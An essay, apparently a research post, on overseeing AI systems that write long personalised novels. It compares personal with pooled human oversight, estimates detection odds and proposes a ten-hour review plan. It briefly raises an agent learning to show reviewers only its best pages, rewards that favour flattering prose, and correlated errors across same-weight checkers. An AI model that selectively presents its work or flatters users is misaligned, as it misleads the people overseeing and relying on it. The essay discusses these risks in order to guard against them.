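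Oversight methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling break a hard task into parts and assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that in AI safety research some parts will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

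The same objection applies to novels, but disagreement about a novel doesn't always mean that someone is wrong. Two readers who disagree about the flow of a paragraph may both be right about their own experience, whereas if two experts disagree about whether an experiment shows that an AI system is safe, at least one of them is wrong. Professional evaluations can fall between these cases. According to *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts who judge business proposals can apply different but equally reasonable standards, so there may be no single expert standard to learn.

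Bowkis and colleagues treat writing as easy for people to supervise, even though its criteria are hard to state. This is reasonable for a short story with one intended reader, but less convincing for a novel that the reader has time to read only once, or for a reward that must satisfy people with conflicting tastes.

Debate should still help with questions about a novel that have correct answers. If one model says the plot is consistent, a critic can quote two conflicting passages for the user to check. The lesson from Elasky and colleagues is that the user should read both passages, since a judge that merely repeats the critic's opinion gains little.

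### Clear authority, but fewer people to notice faults

Personalisation settles whose preferences the agent should follow, a question that Leike and colleagues set aside. If a novel is for one reader, that reader decides whether the prose flows and the ending works. The developer doesn't have to weigh their judgement against other people's, and no expert can overrule it, though it may still be hard to learn.

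The disadvantages are an inference, because none of these studies compared personal and pooled oversight of long creative works. Each personal reward is learned from fewer judgements, and fewer people see the work it produces. Suppose each reader has a 14% chance of noticing a particular contradiction, as the two web novelists did on average. If ten people read the same novel and notice errors independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one will spot it. If the novel has only one reader, adding a checker that finds 55% of contradictions raises the chance of detection from 14% to about 61%, again assuming independence.

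Personalisation can also hide faults in the system. If a shared story model starts dropping minor characters halfway through its novels, thousands of users will see it and some will complain. But the developer may never hear about the same fault when only one person's reward causes it, or may mistake it for that person's taste. The user may not notice either, especially if the reward also favours writing that flatters them.

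The user's authority over voice, rhythm and the choice of ending matters more than these disadvantages, because other readers can't correct a preference that isn't theirs. Personalisation has almost no benefit for spelling and continuity, so it doesn't justify losing judgements and readers there.

### A ten-hour plan for one novel

A developer could divide the work as follows for a user willing to spend ten hours on a 100,000-word novel. This plan combines results from separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

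1. **Test the shared checks.** Before any user arrives, the developer plants known errors in sample novels and measures how many each check finds. The user sees this figure with every report, so "no contradictions found" comes with the warning that the check misses nearly half.
2. **Run the checks on every draft.** Assistants that all users share check spelling, grammar and continuity, and quote the passages behind every problem they report. The writing agent fixes clear errors before the user reads anything.
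3. **Ask the user about passages.** The user reads ten random passages of about 1,000 words from each of four successive drafts and writes a short critique of each. This takes three hours and 20 minutes. The critiques adjust a common judge that has already learned from many people.
4. **Let the user read the final draft.** This takes the remaining six hours and 40 minutes.

If an irritating habit appears in a quarter of a book's passages, a random sample of ten has a 94% chance of including it. Sampling therefore works well for judging voice and rhythm, which run through the whole book, but not for finding an isolated contradiction, which a shared check is much more likely to find. Neither method can establish whether the pace holds up or the ending satisfies, so the user still needs to read one full draft.

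The writing agent shouldn't choose the passages, because it could learn to show only its best pages. Random selection is also good enough for training. Ye and Benton tried selecting stories on which the proxy was unsure or disagreed with the expert, but the resulting proxy was no better than with random selection.

The shared checks should not all run on the same model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes, so several favourable reports are weaker evidence than they appear. They also warn that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to catch. Paid editors could occasionally read whole works to help find what both the checks and the users miss, and the developer could spread the cost across all users.

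Users need a way to overrule a shared check without weakening it for everyone else. Suppose a lighthouse keeper in a user's novel gives two incompatible accounts of a letter. The checker quotes both, and the user replies that the keeper is lying in the second. The system should record that exception for this novel and keep reporting similar contradictions in other people's books.
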